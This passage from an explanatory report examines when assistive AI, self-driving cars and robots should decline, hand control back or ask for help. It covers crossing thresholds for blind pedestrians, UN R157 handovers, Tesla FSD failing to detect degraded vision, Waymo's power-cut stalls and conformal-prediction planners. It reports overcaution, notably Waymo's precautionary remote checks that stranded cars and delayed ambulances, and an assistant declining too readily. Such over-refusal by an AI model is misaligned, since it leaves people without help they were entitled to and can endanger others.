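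*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. An assistant could likewise have one threshold for "safe" and another for "unsafe", both based on its mistakes on labelled examples. The score would then only rank the scenes, and the error rate would come from the labelled examples. Conformal prediction, which robotics researchers use, is a formal way to do this. Some training methods also reward models for giving more accurate scores.

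### The risk people run without help

So far the rule assumes that a person who gets no certificate stays put. In reality some will cross anyway. Let *g* be the chance that they do, and *q* the chance that they then step out at an unsafe moment. Declining now has an extra cost of *gqH*, and the threshold becomes

p < (D + gqH) / (D + H)

If *H* is still 10,000 times *D*, but half of the people go anyway and 6% of their crossings are unsafe, the threshold rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 3%. By this argument, an assistant with one false all-clear in 1,800 would be far safer than no assistant, and a developer who withheld it would be putting people at risk.

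The 6% figure comes from *Street crossing by sighted and blind pedestrians at a modern roundabout* (Ashmead, Guth and colleagues, 2005). Six blind and six sighted people crossed at a two-lane roundabout in light and heavy traffic. About 6% of the blind participants' attempts were so dangerous that someone had to intervene, compared with none of the sighted participants'. The blind participants also waited three times as long to cross, and rarely crossed when a driver gave way.

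Other sites give very different figures. The National Academies' *Guidelines for the Application of Crossing Solutions at Roundabouts* (2016) brings together trials in which a mobility specialist walked with blind pedestrians and stepped in when necessary. These are some of the intervention rates:

| Crossing | Change to the crossing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland County, two-lane roundabout exit | Beacon that shows drivers a red light | 8.7% | 1.7% |
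| Oakland County, three-lane roundabout exit | Beacon that shows drivers a red light | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| Oakland County, two-lane roundabout exit | Flashing yellow beacon | 23.8% | 16.4% |
| Oakland County, three-lane roundabout exit | Flashing yellow beacon | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| Charlotte, separate turning lane | Strips that make approaching cars louder | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Charlotte, single-lane roundabout exit | None | 0.8% | – |
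| Golden, single-lane roundabout exit | None | 0.0% | – |

The red light greatly reduced interventions at the Oakland County exits. Even so, 12.9% of the drivers observed during the red phase at the two-lane exit did not stop, nor did 31.1% at the three-lane exit. On some streets, improving the crossing may therefore protect people more than improving the assistant would.

Error rates are much higher in studies where people only indicate when they would cross. In *Non-visual gap detection at roundabouts by pedestrians who are blind*, Guth, Long and colleagues asked six blind and four sighted people to press a button whenever they thought they could reach the island in the middle of the road before the next vehicle arrived. Both groups made few risky judgements at a quiet roundabout. At two busier ones, the blind participants made more than twice as many risky judgements as the sighted ones,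 and at one exit 70% of the blind participants' judgements were risky. The blind participants also took about three seconds longer to recognise a usable gap, because the noise of the last car hid the sound of the next.

Sighted people make many mistakes by this standard too. Cheong, Geruschat and Congdon (2008), in *Traffic Gap Judgment in People with Significant Peripheral Field Loss*, ran a similar test with five fully sighted people and eight who had lost most of their side vision. When the sighted participants indicated that they could cross, the gap was too short 39% of the time, compared with 62% for those with field loss.

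Cheong and colleagues told participants to assume that no driver would give way, and counted a gap as too short if the person could not finish crossing at their normal speed. In practice drivers slow down and pedestrians hurry, so sighted adults are hit far less often than on 39% of their crossings. To compare people with an assistant, *p* and *q* must therefore refer to the same event. A developer who counts every short gap as an error for the pedestrian must do the same for the assistant, rather than count only its collisions.

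A person's risk also depends on their sight and training. Hassan (2012), in *Are normally-sighted, visually impaired and blind pedestrians accurate and reliable*, found that people with low vision judged gaps as accurately as sighted people when they could use their sight. Using hearing alone, everyone overestimated the gaps, blind participants most of all. Bowman and Liu (2017), in *Individuals with severely impaired vision can learn useful orientation and mobility skills*, tested 12 people who could not see the pedestrian signals at traffic lights. Before training, more than half of their decisions to go came while the signal showed "don't walk". After a mobility specialist taught them to use the sound and movement of cars starting off beside them, 90% of their decisions to go came in the first half of the pedestrian phase.

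Some situations are much safer than these averages suggest. *What did we learn from sitting in lawnchairs* describes research in which people sat by the road and signalled when they heard a vehicle. On straight approaches in quiet conditions, they heard every vehicle at least seven seconds before it arrived, long enough to cross both lanes. At a sharp bend, the average warning was 5.2 seconds. But the straight-road result came from 144 trials, so by the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be about 2%.

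These figures make it reasonable to compare an assistant with the way people travel now. They do not justify certifying a particular crossing at *p* = 3%, because the higher threshold is based on the assumption that a person who gets no certificate will cross at some other, more dangerous moment. If they would walk into the same traffic either way, *q* equals *p*. People who cross anyway also avoid the wait, so declining prevents less harm and causes less delay, both by the same proportion, and the original threshold still applies.

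In the table of 10,000 scenes, the assistant clears five unsafe ones. It can only make those more dangerous, because some people would otherwise have heard the car and waited. It protects people in the 495 unsafe scenes that it does not clear, if they wait. An assistant that only warned of approaching vehicles could provide much of that protection without certifying anything.

Waiting is also a burden, and people with little sight already wait longer. In *Time at the curb, not the rate of head scanning* (Erkat-Cohen, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026), people crossed a virtual street, and those with severe vision loss took 1.82 times as long as sighted people to step off the kerb. An assistant that too readily declines to call a crossing safe would add to that delay.

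### Lower stakes and second chances

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *D*, so it is far less strict for many everyday requests. The ratios below are illustrative.

| Action | *H* divided by *D* | *p* must be below | Error-free all-clears needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a tin that might be the wrong soup | 2 | 1 in 3 | 8 |
| Walking onto a floor that might be wet | 100 | 1 in 101 | About 300 |
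| Taking a pill that might be the wrong one | 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | About 3,000 |
| Crossing a road | 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | About 30,000 |

The same action can belong in different rows for different people. Eating the wrong soup is a minor nuisance for most people but could kill someone with a severe allergy.

A false all-clear does less harm if the person can notice the mistake and undo it in time. If someone tests the floor with one foot while holding a rail, and this catches nine wet floors out of ten, *H* falls from 100 times *D* to about 10 times *D*, and the threshold rises from 1 in 101 to 1 in 11. The threshold doesn't rise in this way for a pill, because the person can't undo swallowing it.

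*D* also changes with the situation. If the person can phone a pharmacist or use a crossing with traffic lights at the next corner, they lose little when the assistant declines, so it should be stricter. They lose much more if they will miss the last bus. For someone who is already in the middle of the road or in a room filling with smoke, staying put may be as dangerous as moving. *D* is then close to *H*, the threshold approaches one half, and the assistant should give its best guess rather than decline to answer.

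## What does driving teach about handing a decision back?

If the software driving a car at speed reaches a limit, doing nothing is dangerous, just as it is for a pedestrian halfway across a road. Car makers therefore have to plan the handover, the transfer of a task or decision from an automated system back to a person.

### Who watches the road

The engineering standard SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive anywhere a person could). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for handovers.

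| Level | Who watches the road | Who must be ready to take over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver, at any moment, even without a request | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | The system | The driver, when the system asks | Automated lane keeping on motorways |
| 4 | The system | Nobody in the car, because the system must be able to stop safely by itself | Waymo's driverless taxis |

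A level 2 car may steer and brake for an entire journey, but United Nations rules leave responsibility with the driver. Waymo (2026) argued in a filing to California regulators that taxi firms using level 2 cars should have to tell passengers that the driver is responsible, and should not call their service "self-driving". The distinction is real, though Waymo has a commercial interest in it.

An automated driving system also has an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, light, speed) in which it is designed to work. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must state this domain when it applies to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit, and must get approval before it expands the area.

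The design domain is a refusal made in advance, much like Aira's ban on judging crossings. But low sun can hit the cameras on a road inside the mapped boundary, so the car must also detect changes as it drives. General-purpose vision assistants accept a photo of any street in any light. OKO's advice to use its app only in daylight is closer to a design domain, but users have to enforce it themselves.

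### The steps of a handover

Regulation 157 (United Nations, 2020), which covers automated lane-keeping systems, gives exact times for a handover at level 3. It came into force in January 2021 and allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

The handover begins when the system detects a limit. If the limit is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must prompt the driver to take over early enough that the car could still stop before reaching it. If the limit is unexpected, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must do so as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation also requires a strategy, such as slowing down or returning control, for conditions that shorten the range of the sensors.

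The request to take over must become more insistent within four seconds. Any film or email on the car's built-in screens must disappear as soon as the request starts, so that the driver can pay attention to the road.

A driver who is asleep cannot respond, so the system checks throughout the journey for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't found at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, it starts a handover.

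The car keeps driving until the driver takes control. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a fallback stop, called a minimum risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request began, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. During the stop, it switches on the hazard lights and slows the car, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at that rate, so it travels more than half a kilometre between the request and the stop. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 metres. The system therefore has to detect its limit while it can still drive competently for that distance.

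A vision assistant has no equivalent of those ten seconds, because it never controlled the user's movements. If it says "I can no longer see the road" to someone halfway across, that person immediately needs another source of information.

### How long people need

In *Take Over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave 32 people in a simulated automated car either five or seven seconds' warning of a hazard. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally reacted worse. A fast response can therefore mean that the driver had too little time rather than that the handover went well.

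Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving*. Take-over time averaged 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a take-over in the experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing something that required looking away from the road.

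A safety rule has to allow for slow drivers, so an average of under three seconds doesn't show that ten seconds is enough. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to resume control on a simulated motorway when nothing urgent was happening. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Some of the slowest were probably being careful, since they had no reason to hurry. Still, with a ten-second limit, the fallback stop would have started before some of them were ready.

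Drivers also need time to drive well after they regain control. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) tracked drivers' eyes and steering after a simulated car returned control. The drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane. They did better when the handover came at a regular, predictable time than when the car handed back control because they had been looking away. A test that measures only the time until the driver touches the wheel would miss most of this adjustment.

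For pedestrians, the equivalent mistake would be to measure how soon someone stops following an assistant's directions. They may stop at once but need much longer to work out where they are, which way they are facing and what the traffic is doing.

### When the system doesn't notice

All of these steps depend on the first. In a silent failure, the system does not detect its own limit, so the driver gets no request and no fallback stop begins.

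Suppose a car detects 95% of the situations it cannot handle and asks the driver to take over. Drivers respond in time to 99% of these requests, but notice the problem only half the time when the car makes no request. In 1,000 such situations, drivers would fail to respond in time to about 10 of the 950 requests, and would miss 25 of the 50 problems the car did not detect. If drivers responded in time to every request, that would prevent only those 10 failures. Raising detection from 95% to 99% would prevent about 20, even if drivers got no better.

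The numbers are invented, but they show why take-over times alone cannot prove that a handover is safe. Drivers may also become less likely to notice a problem unprompted as the system improves, because long periods without trouble give them less reason to watch. Vision-language models can fail silently too, as Fauzan and Surya's fog experiment showed.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

The clearest official record of a possible silent failure concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road, but it is also supposed to detect when its cameras can't see properly and warn the driver.

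The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA reported that a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian in one of them. The agency had identified nine crashes by the time it upgraded the case in March 2026.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes how Tesla developed the warning system. In mid-2021 Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, that update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

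In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or did not alert the driver until just before the collision. An alert that late is little better than none, because drivers need time to work out what is happening. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The same loss of vision can therefore cause the car to miss an obstacle and to fail to detect that it is likely to miss obstacles. A warning system that relies on the same cameras as the driving software may fail just when the driver needs it.

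In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how long each stage of a handover takes: from the view becoming obscured to the system recognising it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Developers of vision assistants could usefully answer the same questions about a covered lens or a van that hides the road.

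In its letter, the agency also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, including why Tesla made the changes. It also asks whether updates meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility, and the braking they cause, made the system miss more real cases. Frequent false warnings annoy drivers and may teach them to ignore the alert, but a stricter threshold for warning can leave drivers unaware of more failures.

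What drivers believed also matters. NHTSA suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The letter lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", but the company's website states in small print that drivers must supervise the system. ChatGPT's live video was similarly inconsistent, warning against navigation and then encouraging users to keep going.

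The investigation, now an engineering analysis, focuses on whether the system can detect degradation and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). It covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes that this stage typically precedes a recall. Opening an engineering analysis does not establish a defect, however, and the July letter still describes the defect as "alleged". Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

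The nine crashes also can't show how often the warning fails, because NHTSA started from collisions and did not count the times an alert worked. There may be other relevant crashes, since NHTSA says limits in how Tesla labelled its data could have led to under-reporting.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The cars could detect dark signals and were designed to treat them as four-way stops. But sometimes they also sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

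Each of these requests was reasonable on its own. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced the checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution." Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the same approach had worked in smaller outages.

According to Waymo, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble at dark signals. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests began to arrive much faster than usual, so answers took longer and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

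A small calculation shows how such a queue can form. Suppose 800 cars each meet a dark signal every four minutes and ask for help at one in ten of them. That makes 20 requests a minute. If each request takes half a minute to answer, eight people can handle only 16 a minute. The queue grows to about 160 cars and then levels off, because waiting cars make no new requests. Each car then waits about ten minutes for help. With 40 cars instead of 800, the same team would get one request a minute and hardly any car would wait.

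Waymo's actual ratio of remote workers to cars is not public. Its representatives declined to disclose it at a city hearing in March 2026, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those 11 hours. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and the company had to retrieve the rest manually. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals. It also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have mistaken stops for cars. Waymo's count includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so not every stop was at a dark signal.

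*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how the delays affected emergency crews. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. came upon a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. At the substation where the outage began, firefighters had to stop and move a Waymo car to make room for more crews.

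Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, which was supposed to help clear stuck cars but was also overloaded. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that its records can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

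Here the harm from declining, *D*, grew with the number of cars that declined, whereas the previous section's rule for weighing mistakes treated it as fixed. One car waiting at a junction briefly delays its passenger and the drivers behind it, but dozens of waiting cars can block an ambulance. A developer who tests cars one at a time would set *D* too low and make the fleet too ready to stop.

Some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a post on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so operators might have to release particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate case. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, said, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem" (quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*).

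Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It can also mark an area as having no power, which explains the dark lights and reduces the need for requests. Giving the cars more evidence is a better remedy than making them less cautious. But fewer requests are an improvement only if the cars still cross as safely, which a count of stops doesn't measure.

The changes did not end the disruption. San Francisco's mayor asked the state for new standards for major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July 2026 (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In August, state officials still approved Waymo's expansion into more of California. San Diego's transit operator had objected, citing the power cut, but the California Public Utilities Commission ruled that such objections belonged in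 other proceedings. LightHouse for the Blind and the National Federation of the Blind of California supported the expansion.

Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that California has also begun to penalize companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. Many harmful delays are shorter than that.

Making a fleet stop less often can also be dangerous, because cars may keep going when they should stop. Later in 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

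### How far the comparison holds

Unlike a driver, who can look up and take over when asked, a blind pedestrian can't rely on sight to take over, but usually has other means and often has more time.

| | Driver on a motorway | Blind pedestrian at the kerb | Blind pedestrian halfway across |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person can use | Sight and the car's controls | Hearing, a cane or dog, and training | The same, while moving through traffic |
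| Time available | Seconds | Usually as long as they like | Seconds |
| If the person does nothing | The car slows down and stops, at level 3 | They stay on the pavement | They stay in the road |

A pedestrian at the kerb is already stopped, which is what Regulation 157 tries to achieve with its fallback stop. An assistant can decline there without a countdown, and the main drawback is delay. Once the person steps off, the situation resembles a motorway handover, except that no system keeps driving while the person takes over. An assistant meant to help throughout a crossing should therefore check, before the person starts, whether it is likely to keep a usable view to the far side. The regulation similarly requires an early request for the driver to take over before a known limit.

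Blind travellers who have been listening to the traffic all along also have an advantage over a driver who has been watching a film, because they have less to catch up on when the assistant declines. They lose that advantage if they have learned to wait for the app's answer instead of listening. Driver studies can measure attention by recording where people look, but listening has no comparable visible sign.

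The form of the request matters more for a blind person than for a driver. Sound works well in a car because it leaves the driver's eyes free for the road, but at a crossing it would mask the sound of traffic. A short vibration would interfere less, if the person had learned what it meant. Regulation 157 similarly reduces interference by clearing the driver's screens.

When a car's system fails without warning, the driver can often see that it is foggy and become more careful. A blind person whose assistant fails the same way may get no such cue. On the other hand, low sun can dazzle a driver and a camera at the same time, but it doesn't affect hearing. A pedestrian who listens as well as using the camera therefore has two sources that are less likely to fail together, although a quiet electric car in fog could still go undetected by both.

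Not every pedestrian has had mobility training, though, and someone who recently lost their sight may have little else to rely on when an assistant declines.

Waymo's queue has a closer parallel in the services that blind people call when an app can't help. An assistant's refusal to one person at the kerb doesn't block the street for others. But if the assistant sends every unclear case to a human interpreter, a snowfall, a power cut or a faulty update could produce thousands of calls at once. Pedestrians told to wait for help would then stand at the kerb much longer than the developer expected, and some would cross without help.

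## How do robots decide to stop, look again or ask?

A household robot that has not seen the bathroom floor can go and look at it, so it has more choices than answering "yes" or "no". Each of these other choices resolves only some kinds of doubt, and only if there is time.

| Option | What it can settle | When it is possible | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing by itself, but it buys time | Standing still is safe | The robot is in the middle of a road |
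| Move for a better view | What is behind an object, or which of two objects is larger | A clear line of sight exists, and the robot can reach it before the scene changes | The answer isn't visible from anywhere |
| Use another sensor | Distance, temperature, weight | The robot carries the sensor and is close enough to use it | The software misreads the data |
| Ask a person | Which object they mean, or what they prefer | Someone is available and can reply in time | The person can't detect the hazard either |

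A phone assistant can't move the camera itself, but it can ask the user to move the camera or the object. ChatGPT, for example, asked a participant to tilt a chocolate bar away from the light.

### Looking again

When the smaller of two objects looks larger, a robot could measure the distance to each one or move until both are about equally far away. Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches on their misleading indoor scenes. With the original picture alone, 25% of answers about size were correct. Adding a depth map, which gives the distance to every point in the picture, raised this to 33%, but answers that matched the misleading appearance also rose, from 57% to 65%. Adding a picture from a better position raised correct answers to 51%.

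In principle, the depth map was enough to compare the objects' sizes, because true size is proportional to pixels multiplied by distance. For example, an object that spans 300 pixels at 2 metres is smaller than one that spans 200 pixels at 4 metres. Ordinary software could do this calculation, but the model mostly failed to, and it hardly ever abstained when it had the depth map. An extra sensor can therefore make a model answer more often without making it much more accurate.

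A robot also has to notice when it needs another view. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 five views of a scene and asked which would best support an answer. It chose correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a harder test, the model first saw only a misleading view. It passed if it answered correctly, or if it abstained and then picked the better view. GPT-5.4 passed 28.5% of the time, slightly below the 30% expected from random choices. It abstained on only about 17% of the misleading views, so it seldom went on to choose another view.

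A developer could make the robot take a second view before every risky action and abstain if the two answers conflict, which would avoid relying on the model's judgement.

Looking more doesn't help with every question. Wu and colleagues tested this by sending a robot through simulated homes to answer questions. They rewrote 184 answerable questions to make them unanswerable but kept the target objects, so the robot's ideal route didn't change. On the unanswerable versions, the robot reached the right place in 61% of runs, down from 77%, and processed 43% more camera frames.

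In one example, a user asks about a pillow without saying which one, and the robot wanders round the house. It should have asked, because no view of the house can reveal which pillow the user has in mind. The average route grew by only 7% because two opposite errors partly cancelled out. Among 100 successful runs, 44 routes became longer because the robot kept searching, and 40 became shorter because it gave up too early.

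### Asking when more than one action remains

A robot that asks about everything is of little use, so robots need a rule for when to ask. The best-known one is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In their main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The instruction is ambiguous, and microwaving the metal bowl could start a fire.

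KnowNo gives a language model the instruction and a text description of the scene. The model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question with these five options, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.

These scores may be badly calibrated. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from examples with known answers. The developer collects *n* such examples and records the score *s* that the model gave to the correct action in each. To retain the correct action at a rate of 1 − ε, the developer calculates

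k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The developer then sorts the values of 1 − *s* from smallest to largest and takes the *k*-th, called *q*. In a new situation, the robot retains every action that scores at least 1 − *q*. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose a developer has 19 examples and wants to retain the correct action 90% of the time. Then *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest value of 1 − *s* comes from the example with the second-lowest score for the correct action. If that score was 0.22, the robot retains every action scoring at least 0.22.

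| Instruction | Scores | Actions retained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the sponge in the sink" | Sponge in sink 0.94, all others 0.06 | One | The robot acts |
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | Plastic bowl 0.49, metal bowl 0.42, all others 0.09 | Two | The robot asks which bowl |
| "Warm up the soup" | Heat it in its metal bowl 0.80, move it to the plastic bowl first 0.15, all others 0.05 | One | The robot puts metal in the microwave |

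The method allows the error in the last row. If the new task comes from the same source as the 19 examples, the score of its correct action is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. The robot drops the correct action only when that score is the lowest or second-lowest, which happens two times in 20.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is

P(the retained set contains the correct action) ≥ 1 − ε

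This probability is an average over possible sets of calibration examples and new tasks. An unusually easy set could make the threshold too strict, so the robot would drop the correct action too often. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and adjusted the threshold so that, with 99% probability, the one calculated from their particular set would meet the target on later tasks.

To turn this into a guarantee about finished tasks, they also assume that the person helps accurately, that the text describes the objects correctly, and that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. Tests with real robots show how much the last assumption matters:

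| Test | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Runs in which the robot asked for help | Correct plans without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food in several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 41% |
| One-step kitchen tasks | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 62% |

In the kitchen, the robot met its target for choosing the right plan but completed only 76% of the tasks. Much of the success also came from the helper. The robot sorted the food without asking anything in only four of its 50 runs.

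Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E whatever they were. The robot still met the target, but it would have needed help 86% of the time instead of 67%. The guarantee holds even with a worse model because the robot asks for help more often.

A more serious gap for certification is that the guarantee applies to all tasks together, not to those in which the robot acts alone. Suppose a robot with a 90% target asks for help in 60 tasks out of 100. All ten permitted errors could fall among the other 40, making a quarter of its unaided actions wrong. Similarly, an assistant that said "safe" whenever that was the only answer left could have a selective risk well above ε.

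High targets also require many examples. With 19 examples and a 99% target, *k* is 20, but there is no 20th value, so the robot has to retain every action and always ask. To allow only one error in 10,000, the limit in the earlier crossing example, a developer would need at least 9,999 examples. With exactly 9,999, the threshold would be the lowest score that the correct answer got in any of them. One blurry scene in which the correct answer scored 0.001 would make the assistant retain both "safe" and "not safe" in almost every scene.

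### When conditions change

Suppose the 19 examples came from a tidy kitchen in daylight, and the robot now works in a cluttered one at night. If the threshold stays at 0.22 and the correct action scores below it in six tasks out of 20, the retained set contains that action only 70% of the time, short of the 90% target. The user gets no warning of this. The robot may not ask more often either, because a model's confidence can stay high as its view gets worse, as it did for four models in Fauzan and Surya's fog experiment.

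Conditions also change as a robot moves, because each decision affects what it sees next. Even if ten decisions were independent and each had a 95% chance of retaining the correct action, the chance of retaining it all ten times would be only about 60%. Ren and colleagues deal with this by giving each calibration sequence a single score, that of its weakest step.

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) extends this idea to routes of varying length. It studies models that follow written directions through scanned buildings. The usual method, which calibrates on individual steps, often fell short of its target. At a 70% target, two of the method's three scoring rules kept only the top-ranked action for two of the models, so in those cases a robot would never have asked for help. *ENCP* instead calibrates on the worst step of each complete route.

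When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes on which the retained set contained the correct action at every step was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. When the researchers calibrated in some buildings and tested in others, that share fell below the target. The average over individual steps still met the target, but this is only limited reassurance because one wrong turn can put a robot where the rest of its directions make no sense.

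A vision assistant would face this problem constantly, since its users take it to streets that its developer has never seen.

### Asking less often, and asking for the right thing

Higher targets mean larger retained sets and more questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) try to reduce the number of questions by changing how they train the language model. They penalise it when a wrong action scores above the threshold, but only if the correct action does too. This teaches the model to find the correct action before it narrows the set. They then calibrate the trained model in the usual way, so the guarantee still applies under matching conditions. In their planning tests, robots trained this way needed help less often than robots trained in other ways.

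A robot should also ask for something that will resolve its doubt. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an older planner, SayCan, that prefers an action only if it fits the instruction and is likely to succeed in the robot's current surroundings. KnowNo, by contrast, assumes the robot can do whatever it decides to do, but asking "Which hole?" won't help if the robot can't fit a block into a hole.

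Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) separate the two problems in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their robot generates several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and describes those outcomes in words. A VLM then picks the outcome that matches the instruction, or "none of the above". Conformal prediction again decides which options to retain:

- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
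- If several options remain, it asks the user what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over, and learns from what they do.

Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement on ambiguous instructions over earlier methods that accepted the VLM's choice without checking it. Vision assistants also need to distinguish an ambiguous request from an unreadable image. If the labels on two bottles are readable, the assistant can usefully ask which bottle the user means. If neither label is readable, the user can't help by pointing to one, so the assistant should request a better photo or suggest asking a pharmacist.

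### Watching for failure during the action

An action can look right at the start and go wrong later, so some robots carry a failure detector that keeps checking as they work. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes one with two parts. A visual detector uses the current camera images to estimate the risk that the task is going wrong. A predictor estimates the risk after the robot's next proposed movement, before the robot makes it. The failure detector raises an alarm if either risk crosses its threshold.

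Liu and colleagues tested whether the predictor uses the proposed movement by replacing it with one from another run of the same simulated task. Balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. This measure is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left undisturbed.

On a real robot, the full system reached a balanced accuracy of 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. The predictor added only about 14 milliseconds to each decision. But Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms without stopping the robot, so their results don't show how many failures stopping would have prevented.

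Silence from such a detector is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The robot failed in half of its attempts to pick up cubes. If the detector was equally good at recognising successes and failures, then in every 100 runs it would have missed ten failures and stayed silent in 40 successes. So one in five silent runs would have ended in failure.

Liu and colleagues set their alarm thresholds using successful runs, which helps limit false alarms but doesn't limit how many failures the system misses. A developer who wanted to treat the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety would have to calibrate on failures instead, and these are harder to collect when they can injure someone.

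Failure detectors also depend on familiar conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) study detectors that read the internal state of a robot's policy, the model that turns images and instructions into movements. The researchers added training and calibration runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions, then tested the detectors on a real robot arm under stronger changes.

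Their main measure, F1, is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are justified. On one of the two policies tested on the real arm, the extra runs raised the average F1 from 0.41 to 0.54. A rule that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. F1 overrates this rule, since nobody could use a robot that always stops, but the comparison shows how unreliable the detector still was. On the other policy, the improved detector scored slightly higher than the rule (0.81 against 0.77). Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the extra runs don't restore the formal guarantee when conditions change.

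Detectors like these learn from failed tasks, which are not the same as dangerous ones. A robot can fail harmlessly by spilling some rice, or succeed in delivering hot tea after nearly tripping a toddler. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test the separate skill of recognising physical danger. A robot with that skill also needs a clear view, because knowing that metal is dangerous in a microwave doesn't help if the robot can't see which bowl is metal and which is plastic.

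### Robot guide dogs

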